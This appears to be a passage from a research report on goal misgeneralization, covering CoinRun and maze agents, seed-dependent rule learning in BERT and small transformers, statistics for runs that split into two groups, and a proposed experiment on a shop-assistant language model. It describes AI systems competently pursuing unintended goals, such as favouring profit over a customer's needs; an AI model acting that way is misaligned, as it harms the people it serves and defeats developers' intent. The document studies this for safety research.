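In reinforcement learning, an agent (a model that chooses actions in an environment) can often earn the same reward by pursuing different goals. If a game rewards reaching a coin, and the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level, going right earns as much reward as looking for the coin. *Goal misgeneralization* happens when the agent meets a situation where the goals conflict and competently pursues the one its developers didn't intend.

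Ambiguity about goals is a form of underspecification, and accurate training signals don't prevent it. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a model that learns from labels that are always correct. It might learn to predict the correct label or to predict the label a human engineer would give. Both policies are optimal in training, but they behave differently on adversarial code that the engineer would misjudge. When the training data fit more than one goal, the random seed might determine which one a model learns.

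### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations. They used CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end.

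Placing the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which an agent trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere.

Langosco and colleagues say the behaviour in their experiments was consistent across multiple random seeds, but they don't say how many seeds they trained or give results for each. We therefore can't tell whether some agents collected more coins than others. Each run took about 30 GPU-hours, so a hundred replicates would have taken 3,000 GPU-hours.

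Still, their result suggests that ambiguous rewards don't always lead to different goals. If the network and the training algorithm strongly favour going right, every seed may produce an agent that goes right.

### How to measure which goal a run learned

The experimenter lists the candidate goals and builds test cases in which those goals require different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) calls these test cases "distinguishing levels". An agent does well on ordinary levels whichever candidate goal it has, so those levels can't show which one it has.

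The choices then have to be compared with a baseline, since an agent that ignores coins will still run into some of them. Langosco and colleagues estimated the baseline by measuring how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The small difference could reflect a weak preference for coins, but it could also mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

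Researchers need to check competence separately, because an agent that misses the coin may be pursuing another goal or may just be bad at the game. One method is to calculate the reward the agent would have earned if the unintended goal had been the real one. A high score on that goal and a low score on the intended one indicate goal misgeneralization. Low scores on both suggest that the agent can't play the new levels well.

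Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test for goal misgeneralization. For a path $\tau$ through the environment, they compare $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, its probability under a mixture of policies that each pursue some goal, with $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$, its probability under a mixture of arbitrary policies. The test requires low reward and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. In a small grid world, paths to the wrong square had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with about 7% for paths that mostly wandered. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

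A simpler check is whether the agent's choices fit a consistent ranking. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape in mazes, then offered them every pair from a set of 24 objects. They gave each object a score $s$ and modelled the probability of choosing $A$ over $B$ as

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

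Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. Most of the agents' behaviour was therefore consistent, even though training had not required them to choose between two rewarded objects.

The list of candidate goals can also be incomplete. The coin at the end of a level is next to a wall, so an agent that runs there might be heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, and the agent went through it all 114 times it got there. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave the highest value to positions just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

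### A thousand maze agents

In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent learned to reach a yellow line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, apparently because it had learned to look for a colour rather than a shape.

*Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) found that shrinking the image to the agent's resolution in this test made lines invisible about half the time and gems about 20% of the time. In some trials, the agent may have chosen the gem because it couldn't see the line.

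They redrew the objects and used a smaller maze, which cut each run from 40 GPU-hours to 40 GPU-minutes. This let them train 100 agents that differed only in the seed, which set both the starting weights and the training levels. They tested all the agents on the same 1,000 levels.

An agent heading for one object stepped on an invisible second object about 20% of the time, so choosing an object 80% of the time counted as a full preference. Competence was measured separately, by the number of steps needed to reach either object. A trained agent averaged 4 steps, and one moving at random averaged 96.

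When the choice was between a yellow gem and a red line, most agents strongly preferred the gem, but several competent agents had no preference. When the line was green, many agents preferred the line and others preferred the gem, and again most were still competent. Sampling noise can't explain such differences, because a rate measured on 1,000 levels has a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

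This seems to happen because images represent yellow as a combination of the red and green channels, so an agent can learn to find a yellow line using either. An agent that relies on the red channel can hardly see a green line, so it goes to the yellow gem. In mazes with a black background, the agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, though many had no strong preference. An agent's choice in this test correlated at about 0.75 with its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The agents' choices therefore depended mostly on which channel they used, which the seed affected, rather than on a preference for colour or shape.

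Ramanauskas and Şimşek then trained 512 agents to reach a white line and looked for unusual behaviour in eleven tests. One competent agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line, and no other competent agent did. They describe such outliers as occurring on a scale of 1 in 500, but they hadn't specified this behaviour in advance, and a search through so many results would probably find some agent that was unique in some way. Still, the preference is too strong to be noise. If such an agent occurs once in 512 runs, ten replicate runs would have only a 2% chance of including one.

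### Variable competence is not variable goals

Large differences in success between seeds don't necessarily mean that the runs have different goals. In *Functional Graphs for Predicting and Explaining Goal Failure in Sparse Goal-Conditioned RL*, Dash (2026) used 20 seeds to train agents to reach a target square on an 8×8 grid. Each agent received the target as an input, and Dash measured how often it reached the target within 16 steps, for every combination of start and target. The success rate averaged 0.44 and ranged from 0.26 to 0.67 across seeds.

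The test covered every combination, and neither the agent nor the grid behaved randomly, so sampling noise did not contribute to the range. But the range measures how well the agents reached the squares they were told to reach. When they failed, they went in loops or stopped at another square.

Goal misgeneralization requires competence in training, and Dash's agents failed at the task they had trained on. Their failures therefore don't qualify, even though an agent that stops at the same wrong square from many starting points can look as if it wanted to go there. Similarly, in the coin game, an agent that collects few coins because it falls into lava has a different problem from one that runs past the coins to the end.

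### Rules that language models learn

Language experiments have tested more seeds, but they study rules for a task rather than goals. In the BERT experiment from the start of this report, a model could do well by analysing the grammar or by assuming that a sentence entails any other sentence made of the same words. McCoy and colleagues tested 100 fine-tuned copies on pairs for which this shortcut gives the wrong answer.

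Across five types of such pairs, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with an average of 28%. Guessing would have given 50%, so the low scores suggest that the copies systematically used the shortcut. The seed made little difference for some constructions. On passive sentences, for example, no copy scored above 4%.

Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024), in *Sometimes I am a Tree*, controlled the ambiguity more closely. They trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. One possible rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front, and the correct, hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause. Both work for every question in the training data, but they give different results for "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move":

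| Rule | Question |
|---|---|
| Linear | Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move? |
| Hierarchical | Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move? |

The models also practised copying statements. When none of these statements had a clause in the middle, like "who doesn't sing", all 50 seeds failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all of the statements had one, the models strongly favoured that rule. Every model answered ordinary test questions perfectly in both cases.

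Mixing the two kinds of statement made the outcome depend on the seed. With some mixtures, some runs ended near 100% accuracy on the distinguishing questions, others ended near 0%, and many fluctuated during training. Qin and colleagues measured instability as the average change in accuracy between checkpoints 2,000 steps apart. Stable runs always ended near 0% or 100%, but unstable ones could end in between.

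The two groups are clear only after excluding the unstable runs. Excluding them is reasonable for studying how rules compete, but the result doesn't show what a developer would get from one run. That run might be unstable, and its final score would then depend on the stopping step as well as the seed.

These results don't contradict those from the coin game, where a small amount of different data made the outcome more reliable, because the added data differs in kind. A level with a randomly placed coin directly penalises the habit of going right, whereas the copied statements only encourage one rule or the other, and no training question shows that the linear rule is wrong.

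### Why runs often form two groups

The same split can occur in pretrained image models. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned models to decide whether two objects in an image are the same, then tested them on other kinds of object. A vision transformer trained on squiggles scored nearly 100% on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs with four of five seeds, but did much worse on all three with the fifth. Another type of network, trained on handwritten characters, did much worse with two of five seeds.

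Tartaglini and colleagues say that the order of the training batches was the only source of randomness, since the starting weights came from pretraining. But they also added a new output layer, so their claim is true only if that layer's starting weights were the same in every run. Hardware could also have introduced randomness. With only one failure in five runs, the true failure rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 72%.

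A low score in such a test can also come from a badly placed cutoff. Vision transformers trained on characters had a median accuracy of 55% on squiggles, but they gave a matching pair a higher "same" score than a non-matching pair with a median probability of 93%. They had evidently learned much of the general rule but placed the cutoff for answering "same" badly. Experimenters should check for this before concluding that two runs learned different rules.

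One reason for two groups is the way the tests work. If two rules give opposite answers on every test item, a run that consistently follows one of them will score near 0% or 100%. Even a smooth spread of tendencies between runs can then look like two groups. Suppose run $j$ has a tendency $d_j$ towards the correct rule and follows it on a share

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-k d_j}}$$

of the items, where $k$ measures how sharply behaviour switches from one rule to the other. If $d_j$ follows a standard normal distribution and $k = 10$, only about 17% of runs score between 10% and 90%. With $k = 1$, about 97% do. The underlying tendencies are the same in both cases and have a single peak.

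Training can also make runs diverge through the mechanism that Hebbar and Hubinger suggest, in which learning one feature early leaves little error from which to learn another. Brown and Young saw a related effect in their mazes. When the goal objects in two training stages shared a feature, such as shape, agents came to value the second object's new feature much less than they would have without the overlap.

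The weights can help to distinguish these explanations. The standard deviation of McCoy's BERT scores was 12 points. It would have been about 25 if every run had scored either 5% or 55%, so the scores don't form two tight groups. But *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* reports later research which found that dividing the copies by score gives nearly the same groups as dividing them by whether a path of low loss connects their weights. This suggests that training led to two kinds of solution, although scores varied within each kind.

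When runs do split, their average can be very misleading. Suppose ten runs choose the intended goal in these percentages of distinguishing test cases:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal (%) | 96 | 95 | 5 | 94 | 95 | 4 | 97 | 93 | 6 | 95 |

The mean is 68%, but every run is at least 25 points away from it. The standard deviation is about 43 points, so "68 ± 43" would include impossible values above 100%. A developer who trains one model will probably get one that nearly always pursues the intended goal, but there is a substantial risk that the model will almost never pursue it.

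A different recipe could have the same mean if each of its ten runs chose the intended goal 68% of the time, but a short test of any one of those models would reveal the problem. For the first recipe, it is more useful to plot every run and report that seven of ten learned the intended goal, with a 95% interval of 35% to 93% for the true share. The median, 94.5%, would hide the three failures.

### What this implies for large language models

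Experimenters can train many copies of a small model on data whose ambiguity they control. A large language model's training data are far more varied and probably include many examples that distinguish between common goals. A few such examples may be enough to determine which goal the model learns. In an experiment by Baines and colleagues, fine-tuning a model on data in which 2% of the examples favoured profit largely overrode its charter.

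Some ambiguities are hard to remove. To teach a model to tell the truth rather than what its evaluators believe, developers need examples in which the evaluators are wrong, but evaluators are least able to label those examples correctly. Without them, more data wouldn't help, and the goal the model learns would depend on its inductive biases and perhaps on its random seed.

Pretraining doesn't remove the problem either, since both BERT and the image models learned different rules in different runs, even when fine-tuned from a shared pretrained model. But those rules applied only to narrow tasks. A chat model may follow different goals in different contexts, so one set of test cases might not show a consistent goal. The maze results also depended on how images encode colour, which has no obvious equivalent in text. The small experiments therefore show that a seed can determine what a model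 learns from ambiguous data, but not how often this happens with the goals of large models.

Recent studies don't fill this gap. Brown and Young's research is the closest to the multi-stage training of chat models. Their main analysis covers 108 maze agents, of which 12 trained on only one object and 96 trained on one object and then another. Preferences from the first stage often persisted, and reversing the order of the stages could change the final preferences considerably.

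But each of the 108 agents had a different training history, so none was a replicate of another. The 96 two-stage agents also came from only 12 first-stage runs. Averages over many agents are fairly good evidence for general patterns, but a difference between two particular orders could be partly due to the seed, given how much preferences varied across seeds in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's mazes. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses several seeds, but its plots of reward for the unintended goal show only means and standard errors, so readers can't tell whether agents trained with different seeds learned different goals.

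No one seems to have published a study that trains many copies of a large language model on data that fit two goals and reports which goal each copy learned. A small version with 30 seeds would cost \$60 to train, at the \$2 per LoRA run assumed earlier. If one run in ten is unusual, 30 runs would have a 96% chance of including at least one unusual run. Researchers could fine-tune a model to act as a shop assistant, using only conversations in which the most suitable product is also the most profitable. They would then test each copy on cases where a cheaper product suits the customer better than the most profitable one. To check competence, they would also ask each copy directly which product is more suitable and which is more profitable. If a copy answers both questions correctly but still recommends the more profitable product, it is more likely to have learned a goal other than suiting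 the customer than to have misunderstood the choice.
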